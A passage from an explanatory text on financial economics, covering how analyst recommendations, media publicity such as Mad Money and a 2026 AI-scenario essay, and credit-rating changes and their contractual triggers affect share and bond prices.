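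Li and Yu assume that analysts' opinions guide investors, and they do not measure share prices. If the assumption is right, how similar the models are matters more than their tendency to favor ESG. Ten upgrades from ten analysts normally give an investor some independent evidence. If the analysts consulted similar models, the ten upgrades may contain little more information than one, yet prompt as much buying as ten independent upgrades. Models that copy published analyst ratings would add to the repetition.

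### Rules on profiting from a recommendation

An analyst whose recommendations move prices could profit by buying a share before upgrading it. In the United States, FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, requires research reports to disclose any financial interest that the analyst or the analyst's household has in the company. Brokers must also stop analysts from trading against their own recommendations, and from trading on a report before its intended readers have had a reasonable chance to act. A separate rule forbids brokers to adjust their own holdings based on advance knowledge of a research report. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator, requires analysts to certify that a report reflects their own views and to disclose whether their pay depended on the recommendation.

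These rules limit trading profits but allow other gains. An analyst who already owns a share can upgrade it and benefit if the price rises, provided he discloses his holding and does not sell while telling others to buy. A broker may not favour some of the clients entitled to a report over others, but it can send research to paying clients before the public sees it. If the price then rises, clients who bought early profit and the broker may earn more commission.

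Disclosure helps only investors who take it into account. In *Are small investors naive about incentives?*, Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2007) used trade sizes on the New York Stock Exchange to distinguish individuals from institutions. Large traders did not respond to buy recommendations and sold after hold recommendations, as if hold meant sell. They discounted positive ratings further when the analyst's firm had underwritten the company's shares. Small traders bought after buy recommendations whether or not the firm had underwritten the shares, and lost money as a result.

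Reforms intended to make analysts more honest may have increased their influence. Since 2000, Regulation Fair Disclosure has barred US companies from privately briefing favoured analysts, and in 2003 a settlement with regulators made large investment banks separate their research from their banking business. In an earlier version of their study, Loh and Stulz found that recommendations were more likely to be influential after these changes, possibly because investors trust analysts more when conflicts of interest are smaller. None of the rules addresses reputation. An analyst who owns no shares can still gain followers, a star ranking and higher pay from an upgrade that proves correct because his followers bought.

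## Price surges after publicity that adds no new information

An analyst who upgrades a share usually offers at least a new opinion, so a lasting price rise may be due to the analyst's reasoning. When a newspaper or television show repeats information investors could already have read, any price change is more likely to come from the publicity itself.

### EntreMed

On a Sunday in May 1998, the *New York Times* ran a front-page story about possible cancer-curing drugs from the biotechnology company EntreMed. EntreMed's shares had closed at $12.06 on Friday. On Monday they opened at $85 and closed near $52, a 39% loss for anyone who bought at the open. Trading volume that day was more than 400 times its normal level. Huberman and Regev describe the episode in *Speculating on a Cure of Cancer*.

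The story contained no new findings. *Nature* had published the research in November 1997, and several newspapers, including the *Times*, reported it then. The share price rose only modestly at the time. The specialists most likely to trade biotechnology shares had therefore had more than five months to assess the evidence.

Other biotechnology shares rose that Monday too, although the article was about EntreMed's drugs. Investors may have thought that progress at one company made the whole field more promising, or they may simply have wanted to own biotechnology shares. The spillover makes a biotechnology index a poor benchmark, for the same reason that the chip index was a poor one in Micron's case.

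The price closed above $30 for the next three weeks, so it gave back at most 55% of the first day's gain. If the article had only prompted a rush of buying, the price should have returned to about $12. Huberman and Regev concluded that public attention had raised the price permanently without any new information. Three weeks is a short time from which to conclude that a change is permanent, but a price that stays at two and a half times its old level is still hard to explain.

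Perhaps investors undervalued the research in November, and the article brought the price closer to its correct level. Investors might have taken the front-page placement itself as a sign that experts took the drugs seriously. But if the research was undervalued, specialists with money at stake had misjudged a paper in *Nature* by more than half the company's value.

The attention may also have made the company more valuable. To raise $50 million for research, EntreMed would have needed to issue about 4.2 million new shares at $12 but only about 1.7 million at $30. Soros described the same feedback in the conglomerates. Huberman and Regev also found signs that the share became easier to trade that day, and investors will pay more for a share they can sell quickly. Neither benefit seems large enough to explain the whole rise.

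Alternatively, the price may have been too high and gone uncorrected for three weeks, perhaps because borrowing the shares to sell them was too expensive. One company's share price is not enough to tell which explanation is right, because EntreMed was also awaiting real research results. Studies of many such episodes can show whether prices usually reverse.

### The Dartboard column

The *Wall Street Journal*'s monthly "Investment Dartboard" column published shares recommended by professionals alongside shares picked at random. *The “Dartboard” Column* (Barber and Loeffler, 1993) found that the professionals' picks earned an average abnormal return of 4% over the two days after publication, while trading volume doubled. The return was nearly twice what earlier research had found for analysts' recommendations. *The Performance of Stocks* (Liang, Ramchander and Sharma, 1995) also found significant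 abnormal returns on the professionals' picks on the day of publication and the day after.

Part of the 4% rise disappeared within 25 trading days. Barber and Loeffler concluded that the rise combined "naive buying pressure" with real information from the analysts. The partial reversal fits that conclusion but does not give an exact split, since prices may have kept reversing after the 25th day. The volume figures show that many more people traded than usual but not who they were, so "naive" is an inference from the reversal.

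### *Mad Money*

Television ratings give researchers a better idea of who is paying attention. *Mad Money* is a CNBC show in which Jim Cramer, a former hedge fund manager, recommends shares. Engelberg, Sasseville and Williams (2009), in *Market Madness?*, studied 391 shares that he recommended buying for the first time between November 2005 and June 2006. The show aired at 6 p.m., after the New York Stock Exchange had closed, so they measured each share's return from that day's close to the next day's open. They then subtracted the average overnight return of companies with a similar size and ratio of book value to market value.

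The average abnormal return was 3.38%. It was 6.69% among the smallest fifth of companies and 0.67% among the largest fifth. On average, a company's market value rose by $56 million overnight.

Cramer might have been choosing companies that were already in the news, so Engelberg and colleagues searched for other articles about each company from the day before the recommendation to the day after. Once they allowed for company size, other news made no significant difference to the overnight return. They also looked at trades on an electronic network that stayed open in the evening. Prices rose between 6 and 7 p.m., while the show was on air, and did not respond while Cramer was recording it. This timing makes leaks from the studio an unlikely explanation, and makes it hard to attribute the rise to news from earlier in the day.

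Prices rose more when more high-income households were watching. The 6 p.m. broadcast had an average audience of 213,000 people, with a range of 73,000 to 304,000, according to Nielsen, the audience-measurement company. When the number of watching households with incomes above $60,000 rose by one standard deviation, or about 34,000, the overnight return rose by more than 0.8 percentage points. The number of poorer households watching made no detectable difference. Wealthier households own most shares, so this suggests that viewers were the buyers, though the ratings don't identify who placed each order.

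Prices rose more for shares that Cramer discussed at length than for those in his "lightning round", in which viewers chose the companies. They also rose more when he recommended fewer shares that evening. The first result could mean that his longer discussions contained more information. The second is easier to explain by attention, because viewers have to divide limited money among the evening's recommendations.

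Prices then fell. The average cumulative abnormal return peaked at just over 3% two days after the show and was below 2% by the nineteenth trading day. The fall was concentrated in companies with no other news:

| Recommended shares | Abnormal return after the first day | After 50 trading days |
|---|---|---|
| No other news about the company | 3.8% | 1.1% |
| Other news about the company | 2.0% | 2.7% |

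The first group lost about 70% of its gain. Companies without other news also tended to be smaller, so part of the difference between the rows comes from company size. The remaining 1.1% could reflect information, or price pressure that had not yet worn off.

Engelberg and colleagues also tested whether Cramer could pick shares, by measuring the returns from following his advice after adjusting for risk and well-known patterns in returns. On this measure, investors who bought one day after the show lost money. For the no-news companies, the loss was 1.1% a month over a holding period of 50 trading days. Even investors who bought before the overnight jump made no statistically significant gain, although seven months of recommendations is too short a record to rule out some skill. Judged on the next morning's prices, however, his picks beat similar shares by more than 3%.

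### Why buyers outnumber sellers, and why the price takes weeks to fall

Publicity tends to raise prices because anyone can buy a share they have just heard about, but most people can sell only shares they already own. A viewer persuaded by Cramer's argument can buy that evening, while one who thinks he is wrong and does not own the share usually does nothing. Engelberg and colleagues reported in the published version of *Market Madness?* (2012) that Cramer's sell recommendations had only weak effects on prices, which fits this explanation.

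After *Mad Money*, professional traders bet against the rise by selling borrowed shares, a practice called short selling. Short sales rose from 2.5 per 1,000 shares outstanding on the day of the show to 4.2 the day after. The fee for borrowing shares also rose, especially for those whose prices had jumped the most.

Suppose a share worth $10 jumps to $10.60 and a trader expects it to return to $10 over 50 trading days. Selling the share short would earn 60 cents, but a borrowing fee of 20% a year would take about 41 cents of that, leaving 19 cents of profit. The bet is also risky. If the standard deviation of the share's abnormal returns is 3% a day, it is about 21% over 50 days, several times the 5.7% the trader hopes to gain. Even a trader who is right about the share could face heavy losses and have to close the position before the price falls.

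The economists Shleifer and Vishny predicted in 1997 that mispricing would last longest where such risks are highest. In support of this, Engelberg and colleagues found larger overnight returns for shares whose prices varied more for reasons unrelated to the rest of the market. Short sellers could reduce the risk by betting against many recommendations at once. In the smallest fifth of companies, selling short the day after the show and buying back thirty trading days later would have earned more than 4.6%, before the cost of borrowing the shares.

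### Repeated news

Most companies never appear on a front page or on *Mad Money*, but the press often repeats old news about them. Tetlock (2011), in *All the News That's Fit to Reprint*, measured how stale each story was by comparing its text with the previous ten stories about the same company. The more a story repeated the earlier ones, the less the share price moved that day. Investors therefore recognise much old news as old, and EntreMed's surge was an extreme case.

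They do not discount stale news completely, however. When a share moved on a day of stale news, it tended to move in the opposite direction over the following week. Individual investors traded more aggressively on news when it was stale, and the reversal was larger in shares that individuals traded more than average. Tetlock thus has evidence about who was trading, whereas Barber and Loeffler had to infer it.

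Similar wording is an imperfect measure of staleness. A story that repeats ten earlier articles almost word for word may also add one important figure. Such cases should make reversals harder to find, since investors would be right to react to the new figure. But stale stories often follow a major event, and some of the reversal may correct the market's first reaction to that event.

Researchers who later examined articles on Bloomberg's financial terminals distinguished reprints from stories that recombine several old ones. Recombinations moved prices more than reprints did, and their price moves were more likely to reverse within a week. Over time, investors have reacted less to stale news overall, but the gap between their reactions to recombinations and to reprints has widened. Readers can easily recognise a reprint but may mistake a recombination of old facts for new information.

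### A scenario that its authors said was not a prediction

On Sunday 22 February 2026, the investment research firm Citrini Research published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, an essay written with Alap Shah in the form of a memo from June 2028. It describes an economy in which AI has replaced large numbers of office workers, unemployment is 10.2%, and the S&P 500 has fallen 38% from a peak in October 2026. Companies lay off workers and spend the savings on AI, which lets them lay off more workers, and the people who lose their jobs spend less. Citrini Research calls this "a negative feedback loop with no natural brake", although in Soros's terms the feedback is positive, because each round reinforces the last.

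The essay was labelled "a scenario, not a prediction", but it named real companies and included invented future headlines about them, some reporting share-price falls. In the scenario, Mastercard drops 9% the day after its results for the first quarter of 2027. Software agents ruin DoorDash, the food-delivery company, because they compare prices for customers and don't favour any one app. Fortune (2026) called James Van Geelen, founder of the firm that published the essay, the top finance writer on the newsletter platform Substack, so the essay had a large potential audience among investors.

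On the Monday, DoorDash fell 6.6%, according to Newswav's *Doomsday AI report goes viral*. The software companies Datadog, CrowdStrike and Zscaler each fell more than 9%, and IBM fell 13%, its worst day since 2000. American Express and the investment firms KKR and Blackstone, all mentioned in the essay, also fell. The S&P 500 lost 1% and the Dow Jones 1.7%. The Free Press Journal, in *AI Set To Devastate White-Collar Jobs & Spark Economic Spiral*, reported that the essay "directly contributed" to the sell-off. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested more cautiously that the dip "may have been the first partly caused by" a self-published work of fiction.

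Bloomberg was right to be cautious, because there was also news about US trade policy that day. If DoorDash normally moves one for one with the index, its abnormal return was about −5.6%. That figure is right if trade news caused the market's fall, but it understates the essay's effect if the essay caused it. As with overnight recommendations, Monday's opening prices also reflect everything else that had happened since Friday.

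IBM's fall is especially doubtful evidence of the essay's effect. The essay's account of the software industry centres on ServiceNow, a maker of workflow software, and mentions smaller firms such as Asana and Monday.com. IBM is not one of the essay's main examples, yet its shares fell about twice as far as those of DoorDash, which Citrini called the "poster child" for this kind of disruption. That suggests something besides the essay was affecting IBM. Before attributing the fall to Citrini, a researcher would have to check what IBM and its competitors announced that day and compare the timing with IBM's price, minute by minute.

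Press lists of falling shares are also a biased sample, because journalists look for companies that fell and then for a reason. A fairer test would start with every company the essay names and compare each with a similar company it does not name. In the essay, American Express suffers more than Mastercard, and Visa recovers some of its losses. If the falls on the Monday followed the same order, trade policy would be an unlikely cause, but general anxiety about AI would still be a possible one, since it could hurt the same companies.

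Even if the essay caused some of the falls, investors may have been reacting to its argument and not just to the publicity. An essay with no new facts can draw attention to a risk that investors had overlooked. Citrini measured its scenario's 38% fall from a later peak, so suppose the scenario would lower that Monday's prices by 30%. If the essay persuaded investors that the scenario's probability was 5% instead of 2%, the index should have fallen by about 0.9%, close to what happened. This reasoning works less well for DoorDash, because if the scenario would destroy 80% of the company's value, a 6.6% fall requires the probability to rise by about eight points, not three. Investors may have thought software agents could ruin DoorDash without a wider economic crisis, or they may have sold it because they had just read its name.

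Within days, Frank Flight of the trading firm Citadel Securities published a rebuttal based on current economic data (Fortune, 2026). Whether the shares later recovered would be weaker evidence than the average reversals after *Mad Money*, because even if DoorDash's shares regained their full 5.6% loss over several weeks, the recovery would be hard to distinguish from ordinary price movements.

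## What a credit-rating change tells investors

Bond prices move when a credit-rating agency changes a grade, even though much of the agency's evidence is public. Professional lenders might seem less likely than Cramer's viewers to react to publicity that adds no facts, because they can judge borrowers for themselves.

A bond is a loan that investors can trade. The borrower promises fixed payments, and the yield is the annual return an investor earns by buying the bond at today's price and receiving every payment. When the price falls, the yield rises, because the same payments cost less. A credit rating is a forecast of whether the borrower will make those payments, given as a grade rather than a probability. Moody's grades run from Aaa, the safest, through Aa, A, Baa, Ba and B down to C, and numbers divide most of them further, so that A1 is better than A3. Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch,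 the other two large agencies, use similar scales that start at AAA.

Bonds rated Baa3 or better by Moody's, or BBB− or better by S&P and Fitch, are investment grade, and the rest are speculative grade, or "junk". Some funds and regulated institutions must sell bonds that fall below that line, so crossing it can move a bond's price regardless of what investors think of the borrower. The agencies also announce when they may soon change a grade. Moody's calls this a review, and S&P puts the borrower on its CreditWatch list.

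John Moody sold his first ratings to investors in a book in 1909, but since the 1970s rating agencies have charged the issuer, the company or government that borrows. *The Value of Ratings* (Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt, 2024) cites a sizable literature finding that this arrangement distorted the ratings of many securities. An agency that depends on fees from borrowers has a reason to rate them generously, so investors may find its downgrades more believable than its upgrades.

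### How shares and bonds react

*The effect of bond rating changes on common stock prices* (Holthausen and Leftwich, 1986) found that a company's shares fell when an agency downgraded its bonds but did not respond to an upgrade. Later event studies found the same asymmetry, according to Kim's *Bankruptcy Probability Changes and the Differential Informativeness of Bond Upgrades and Downgrades*.

Bondholders do react to upgrades. Hand, Holthausen and Leftwich (1992), in *The Effect of Bond Rating Agency Announcements on Bond and Stock Prices*, measured daily bond returns around rating changes by Moody's and S&P, and found that prices rose on upgrades and fell on downgrades. When the researchers excluded announcements that coincided with other disclosures about the company, the results weakened for downgrades but not for upgrades. So agencies, like analysts, sometimes downgrade a company on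 news that would have moved the price anyway.

One possible reason shares respond only to downgrades is that companies publicise their own good news, so an upgrade is more likely to repeat something investors know. Another is that a downgrade changes the probability of bankruptcy more than an upgrade does. Suppose borrowers in three neighbouring grades have a 1%, 2% and 5% chance of bankruptcy. An upgrade from the middle grade lowers the risk by one percentage point, while a downgrade raises it by three.

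### How much investors already expect

If investors think a downgrade is likely, they lower the price before it happens. Let p be the probability they give it and D the total fall it would cause. The price has already fallen by p × D, so on the day itself it falls by only

(1 − p) × D

If a downgrade would lower the price by 5% in total (D) and investors think it is 80% likely (p), the price falls 4% beforehand and 1% on the announcement. If the agency then decides against the downgrade, the price recovers the 4%. Hand and colleagues had to allow for investors' expectations when they studied additions to the Credit Watch list. They found reliable effects on bond prices once they used a model to separate expected additions from unexpected ones.

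Suppose the price of a company's securities falls 4% before a rating agency downgrades the company, and another 1% on the day of the announcement. If investors sold early because they expected the downgrade, its full effect was 5%, but an event study that begins on the day of the announcement would report only 1%. The earlier fall may instead have had nothing to do with the agency. Investors may have read the company's weak accounts and sold for the same reason that the agency later downgraded it. A forecast published after a price move may therefore still have caused it, because investors can trade on a forecast that they expect.

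Credit default swaps show this anticipation more clearly than bonds, many of which trade rarely. A swap is a form of insurance in which the buyer pays an annual fee, called the spread, and the seller covers the loss if the borrower defaults. If a default would cost the seller 60% of the sum insured, a spread of 1.2% implies a default probability of about 2% a year, or less if the seller also charges for bearing the risk. Traders can revise this forecast at any moment, while a rating may stay the same for years.

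Hull, Predescu and White found in 2004 that the swap market at least partly anticipates downgrades. Norden and Weber's *Informational Efficiency of Credit Default Swap and Stock Markets* examined announcements by all three agencies from 2000 to 2002. Swap spreads and share prices moved before downgrades and before reviews for downgrade. Reviews by S&P and Moody's had the largest effect of any announcement, which makes sense if investors learn most from the review and the downgrade only confirms it.

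*Are Credit Ratings Still Relevant?* (Chava, Ganduri and Ornthanalai, 2012) used rating changes from 1998 to 2007 to test whether credit default swaps had replaced ratings as a source of news. After swaps began trading on a company's debt, its shares fell significantly less on a downgrade. Swap spreads also explained differences in bond yields better than ratings did. Swaps tend to exist for large, well-known companies, whose shares might react less anyway. Comparing the same company before and after its swaps began trading reduces that problem, though the company may also have become better known in the meantime.

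Rating agencies have sometimes known things that traders did not. Regulation Fair Disclosure, which banned companies from briefing analysts privately, at first exempted rating agencies. Jorion, Liu and Shi found in 2005 that share prices moved more in response to rating changes after the rule took effect than before. Because analysts no longer got private briefings, a rating became one of the few ways a company's private information could affect its share price.

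### Moody's finer grades of 1982

An ordinary downgrade follows trouble at the company, and the trouble alone would lower the price. On 26 April 1982 Moody's changed its grades for a different reason, to split its main letter grades into three. A bond rated A the day before was now rated A1, A2 or A3. This was the first refinement in the 73-year history of Moody's ratings, according to *The Independent Impact of Credit Rating Changes* (Liu, Seyyed and Smith, 1999).

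Kliger and Sarig (2000), in *The Information Value of Bond Ratings*, saw that Moody's refinement of its bond grades avoided the main difficulties of a normal event study. The companies' risks had not changed, so there was no new trouble whose effect could be confused with the rating's. Moody's gave no warning, so investors could not trade on the change in advance. And because Moody's refined every bond's grade at once, it could not time the change for each company, as an analyst does.

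Some of the new grades were still predictable. If a bond already yielded more than other A bonds, investors evidently thought it weaker, and an A3 gave them little new information. So Kliger and Sarig looked at whether each grade was better or worse than expected. Tang (2009) confirmed in *Information asymmetry and firms' credit market access* that yields before the refinement partly predicted whether a bond would move up or down.

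Kliger and Sarig found that when a company's new credit rating was better than expected, its debt gained value and its shares lost value. When the rating was worse than expected, the reverse happened. The combined value of debt and shares did not change. They also looked at options, contracts whose prices depend on how much investors expect a share to fluctuate. The expected fluctuation fell after better ratings and rose after worse ones.

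It may seem odd for a good grade to hurt shareholders. Suppose a company owes lenders $60 next year, and its assets will then be worth one of two amounts, each equally likely. Ignoring interest, investors value each claim at its average payment:

| | Riskier company | Safer company |
|---|---|---|
| Assets next year | $40 or $160 | $70 or $130 |
| Lenders receive | $40 or $60, worth $50 today | $60 either way, worth $60 today |
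| Shareholders receive | $0 or $100, worth $50 today | $10 or $70, worth $40 today |
| Whole company today | $100 | $100 |

If investors thought the company was the riskier kind and a better grade persuades them it is the safer kind, its debt gains $10 and its shares lose $10. The shares can now rise or fall by 75% over the year instead of 100%, so option prices imply less fluctuation. Kliger and Sarig's results all fit this account. The new grades gave investors some information about how risky companies were, but not about how much they were worth overall.

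Investors' reactions to a rating label can't easily explain why a company's bonds fall while its shares rise. Holders alarmed by an A3 might well sell the bonds and push their price down, but they would have no reason to bid up the shares.

Bernstein and colleagues object that even this design cannot isolate the effect of information, because rules and investment mandates already referred to ratings in 1982. A bond that moved from A to A3 was now closer to speculative grade, and its price may have fallen because investors expected lower demand for it, not a default. This is a serious problem for the bond results. Liu and colleagues found a significant change in yields on bonds that the refinement marked down and concluded that agencies provide information, but the rules could produce the same change. Lower expected demand explains the share results less well, since a company that expects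 to pay more for credit should be worth less to its shareholders, not more.

The 1982 grades also affected what companies did next. Tang found that companies whose bonds moved up borrowed more cheaply, issued more debt, relied more on debt relative to shares, and invested more than companies whose bonds moved down. Cheaper credit makes default less likely, which helps a good grade come true, but extra debt makes default more likely. The combined effect could make the grades more or less accurate.

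### The ratings of 1909

Bernstein and colleagues studied Moody's first book, which graded most of the listed bonds of American railroads in April 1909, because no rules depended on those ratings. Among bonds that received the same grade, they compared those whose grade was worse than their yield had implied with the rest. After publication, yields on the first group rose by 0.14 to 0.26 percentage points more than yields on the others. That difference is equivalent to a price fall of about 2% to 4% on a 30-year bond yielding 4.9%, roughly the average yield implied by their figures.

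The two groups' yields had not been diverging beforehand, but the gap widened steadily afterwards and showed no sign of reversing. The result also held among different bonds of the same railroad, so a separate misfortune at the poorly graded companies is unlikely to explain it.

Bernstein and colleagues could largely reproduce Moody's grades from financial data that several publishers already sold, much of which Moody himself had published in his earlier manuals. They conclude that a simple letter helped less-informed investors use facts that were available but difficult to interpret. The gap between buying and selling prices narrowed on rated bonds, which supports this conclusion because the gap should narrow when dealers worry less about trading with somebody who knows more. Bond yields rose little after a bad grade for companies with leading investment bankers on their boards, perhaps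 because investors already trusted the bankers' judgement.

Within a few months newspapers were printing tables of bonds with the same grade and recommending trades based on differences in their yields. Traders who followed that advice would have pushed the yields together even if Moody had graded some bonds wrongly. Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge that an evaluator can strongly affect a market and still be mistaken. Their evidence shows that the grades changed what investors believed without legal compulsion, but not that the new prices were more accurate.

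Ratings may matter less now that company accounts are easier to obtain. However, *Credit Ratings and the Cost of Municipal Financing* (Houben, 2019) summarises research on US local government bonds which found that ratings still had a significant economic effect apart from regulation.

### The downgrade of the United States in May 2025

Just after the market closed on Friday 16 May 2025, Moody's cut the rating of the United States from Aaa to Aa1. It was the last of the three agencies to remove the country's top rating, after S&P in 2011 and Fitch in 2023 (The DESK, *Moody's strips US of its final triple-A*). Moody's blamed budget deficits and rising interest costs. Both were public knowledge, and agencies don't get private information about a government's accounts comparable to what companies tell them in private briefings. Reuters' *Longer-dated bonds hit as Moody's cuts AAA rating* (2025)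 described the cut as not much of a surprise. MNI's *Moody's Downgrades US's AAA Rating As Deficits Seen Ballooning* noted that Moody's had already put the country on a negative outlook, though investors may not have expected the downgrade that day.

The size of the reaction depends on when it is measured:

| Time | Yield on ten-year US government bonds |
|---|---|
| Friday evening, after the announcement | Up 3 basis points, to 4.48% |
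| Early Monday in Asia | Little changed, around 4.48% |
| Later on Monday | Up more than 10 basis points from Friday's close |

The Friday figure comes from Freespoke's *Moody’s Downgrades US Credit Rating to Aa1, Citing Soaring Government Debt*, the early Monday figure from the South China Morning Post, and the last from CME Group's *Yields Rise, Dollar Down after Moody's Downgrades US*. A rise of 3 basis points lowers the price of a ten-year bond by about 0.24%, and a rise of 10 lowers it by about 0.8%. The 30-year bond yield also rose briefly above 5% on the Monday, according to Axios' *Markets flinch on Moody's news* (2025).

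The 3-basis-point rise is the better estimate of the immediate response, but it may be too low because few large investors trade on a Friday evening. The 10-basis-point rise covers a period long enough for everyone to react, but that period also includes a weekend of other news. Congress was debating unfunded tax cuts, and President Trump was renegotiating trade deals. Both affect the deficit or the economy, and therefore the yield. The yield was still at Friday evening's level when trading resumed in Asia, which is evidence against attributing the whole rise to Moody's.

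The dollar also fell that Monday, while futures on the S&P 500 lost less than 1%. Investors might sell both the government's bonds and its currency because they fear for its finances or because of tariffs. CME Group described the downgrade as the latest in a series of worries that began with the tariff turmoil in April.

In 2011, by contrast, US government bonds rallied after S&P's downgrade because frightened investors bought them for safety (Fortune, 2025). An event study of that episode, taken literally, would imply that the downgrade had made American debt more attractive. Two downgrades fourteen years apart are too few to estimate the average effect of such an announcement. The 1982 refinement made an estimate possible because many bonds could be compared on one day.

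If yields stay higher after a downgrade, they add to the costs the agency was worried about. An extra 10 basis points on $1 trillion of borrowing costs the government another $1 billion a year. The United States can easily afford that, but a larger rise could push a weaker government closer to default.

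## Rating thresholds in rules and contracts, and the forced selling they cause

Many rules and contracts refer to credit ratings, so when an agency lowers a rating below a stated grade, somebody may have to sell a bond, hand over collateral or repay a loan. Regulators call this a cliff effect, because a small change in the rating has a sudden, large consequence.

Suppose a life insurer holds $100 million of a company's bonds, and a rating agency downgrades them from BBB−, the lowest investment grade, to BB+. US regulators require insurers to hold capital, meaning their owners' money, to absorb possible losses. Until 2021 a life insurer needed capital of about 1.3% of the value of a BBB bond and 4.6% for a BB bond, so its requirement on this holding would rise from $1.3 million to $4.6 million. If the insurer is short of capital, it sells the bonds. Other insurers face the same rule and are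 reluctant to buy, so the price must fall far enough to attract someone else. The downgrade can therefore lower the price even if neither the buyer nor the seller believes the agency.

| Where the threshold is | What can happen when a rating falls below it |
|---|---|
| Insurers' capital rules | The insurer must hold more capital or sell the bond |
| Investment funds' mandates | The fund must sell the bond |
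| Central banks' lending terms | Commercial banks can borrow less against the bond, or nothing |
| Loan contracts | The borrower pays more interest or must repay early |
| Derivatives contracts | The company must hand over collateral, or the other party can end the contract |

Loan contracts often set an interest rate for each credit rating in a pricing grid. *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?* (Herpfer and Maturana, 2025) describes the grid in a $2.25 billion credit line that Disney took out in 2005. Disney would pay 0.13 percentage points above a benchmark interest rate if S&P rated it A or A+, 0.14 points at A−, and 0.30 points at BBB− or worse. A fall from A+ to A would cost nothing, but a fall from A to A− would cost up to $225,000 a year. About $900 billion of loans have interest rates that depend only on ratings. In a 2002 Moody's survey cited in *Feedback Effects of Credit Ratings*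 (Manso, 2011), 87.5% of companies reported rating triggers in their financial contracts.

### Insurers and fallen angels

Traders call a bond that loses its investment grade a fallen angel. Ellul, Jotikasthira and Lundblad (2009), in *Regulatory Pressure and Fire Sales in the Corporate Bond Markets*, studied 1,179 such bonds from 2001 to 2005. Insurers held about 34% of investment-grade bonds on average but only 8% of speculative-grade ones, so a downgrade to speculative grade could make many holders want to sell at once.

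They measured abnormal returns from twenty weeks before the downgrade, allowing for changes in interest rates, credit spreads and the stock market. The median bond had lost about 10% two weeks before the downgrade and was still down about that much four weeks after it. By the twentieth week after the downgrade, the loss had shrunk to about 2%. Investors who bought in the first five weeks and sold in weeks 16 to 20 earned a median abnormal return of about 6%.

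Much of the price fall came before the downgrade, as it should when investors expect one. Agencies had rated 78% of the bonds one step above speculative grade, and insurers were already net sellers twenty weeks before the downgrade. Their net sales peaked in the week of the downgrade at over $1.3 million per bond.

For comparison, Ellul and colleagues used bonds that agencies cut to BBB−, the lowest investment-grade rating. These bonds also suffered bad news, but their holders did not face the tighter rules. The bonds lost between 3.5% and 3.9% and did not recover, which suggests that their fall reflected information. In the week of the downgrade, insurers' net selling of the fallen angels was almost three times their net selling of the BBB− bonds.

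Insurers with less capital relative to their risks were more likely to sell, and the bonds they held fell further in price. In the five weeks after the downgrade, the median loss exceeded 14% on bonds held by poorly capitalised insurers and was under 8% on bonds held by well-capitalised ones. Insurers short of capital may have chosen riskier bonds, but that alone would not explain why the larger loss later reversed.

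These estimates come from an early draft. In the version published in 2011, Ellul and colleagues make a narrower claim, that prices fell and then recovered for bonds that insurers were likely to sell because of regulation. The effects appeared larger when the insurance industry was in distress and other potential buyers were short of capital.

Ambrose, Cai and Helwege dispute that forced selling alone lowers prices. They looked at fallen angels whose issuers' shares did not react significantly to the downgrade, a sign that the downgrade contained little news. Insurers still sold quickly, but this put little or no pressure on prices. Dealers have less reason to lower their quotes if they know a rule is making the insurer sell.

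The two findings are compatible if forced sales depress prices mainly when buyers are also unsure what the company is worth. A buyer of a troubled company's bonds can't tell how much of the selling is required by rules and how much comes from investors with bad news. Momin finds in *Rising from the Ashes* that dealers absorb the bonds after the downgrade while prices fall, and that prices recover as the dealers gradually sell to new investors, which suggests that at least some of the pressure is temporary.

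### Tests in which only the rule changed

The price recovery after a forced sale distinguishes the effect of selling pressure from that of new information only if the later price is correct. Studying a change in a rating's legal status avoids this problem. In February 2003 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) recognised a fourth agency, Dominion Bond Rating Service, for use in rules on bond investment. Dominion was already rating companies, so its opinions weren't new, but they now counted under the rules.

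Bond yields then moved in the direction implied by Dominion's ratings. Kisgen and Strahan (2010), in *Do Regulations Based on Credit Ratings Affect a Firm's Cost of Capital?*, estimate that a Dominion rating one notch higher lowered a company's cost of debt by 0.39 percentage points, or $3.9 million a year on $1 billion of borrowing. The effect came from companies that Dominion rated more favourably than the other agencies did, as one would expect if an extra good rating helps a bond qualify under a rule. If recognition had worked by making investors trust Dominion more, they should also have reacted to its less favourable ratings.

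A private company can also change a threshold. In 2005 Lehman Brothers changed how its bond indices treated bonds on which the agencies disagreed, and some of these bonds moved from speculative to investment grade though no agency had changed its rating. Manso reports that a 2010 study by Chen, Lookman, Schürhoff and Seppi found positive abnormal returns on those bonds after the announcement.

Kisgen (2018) studied 2006 changes in rating methodology and found that the companies most affected altered their financing and investment, much as companies did after Moody's refined its grades in 1982.

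### Enron and AIG

In November 2001 the energy company Enron admitted that it had overstated its past profits by $586 million. On 9 November S&P lowered its rating to BBB−, the lowest investment grade. Enron disclosed in its next quarterly report that the downgrade required it to repay or secure a $690 million note, and that losing its investment-grade rating could require it to repay or secure another $3.9 billion. On 28 November the rating agencies cut Enron to speculative grade, and its rival Dynegy abandoned a planned takeover. Enron filed for bankruptcy on 2 December.

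The triggers hastened Enron's collapse but were not its main cause. Enron had reported false profits, and few lenders would have refinanced it at any rating. Still, the rating agencies faced a difficulty, because the final downgrade would require early repayment of debts that Enron could not pay. A few days after the bankruptcy, S&P explained that it did not usually count triggers against a borrower: "To lower a rating because we might lower it makes little sense". Manso objects that this makes ratings inaccurate, since two otherwise identical companies with different triggers will default at different times. In 2004 S&P changed its position, saying that a rating can reflect vulnerability to triggers.

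The insurer AIG had sold credit default swaps on securities backed by mortgages and other loans. Its contracts required it to hand over cash collateral as those securities lost value, and more if its own rating fell. By the end of July 2008 it had handed over about $16.5 billion. It warned investors that, based on its exposures at that date, a downgrade to A1 by Moody's and A+ by S&P would let its counterparties demand up to $13.3 billion more.

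On 15 September, the day Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy, all three agencies cut AIG's rating by two or three notches. AIG later estimated that it had needed more than $20 billion at short notice for collateral and payments on terminated contracts. On 16 September the Federal Reserve agreed to lend it up to $85 billion.

AIG's downgrade is a clearer case of a rating causing harm, because the contracts set the extra payments in advance and the company did not have the cash. But AIG was also losing cash in its securities-lending business, and falling mortgage prices would have led to further collateral calls even without a downgrade. The triggers left it with a day or two to find money that it might otherwise have had weeks to raise, at a time when other financial companies were also short of cash.

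### How several ratings can all be accurate

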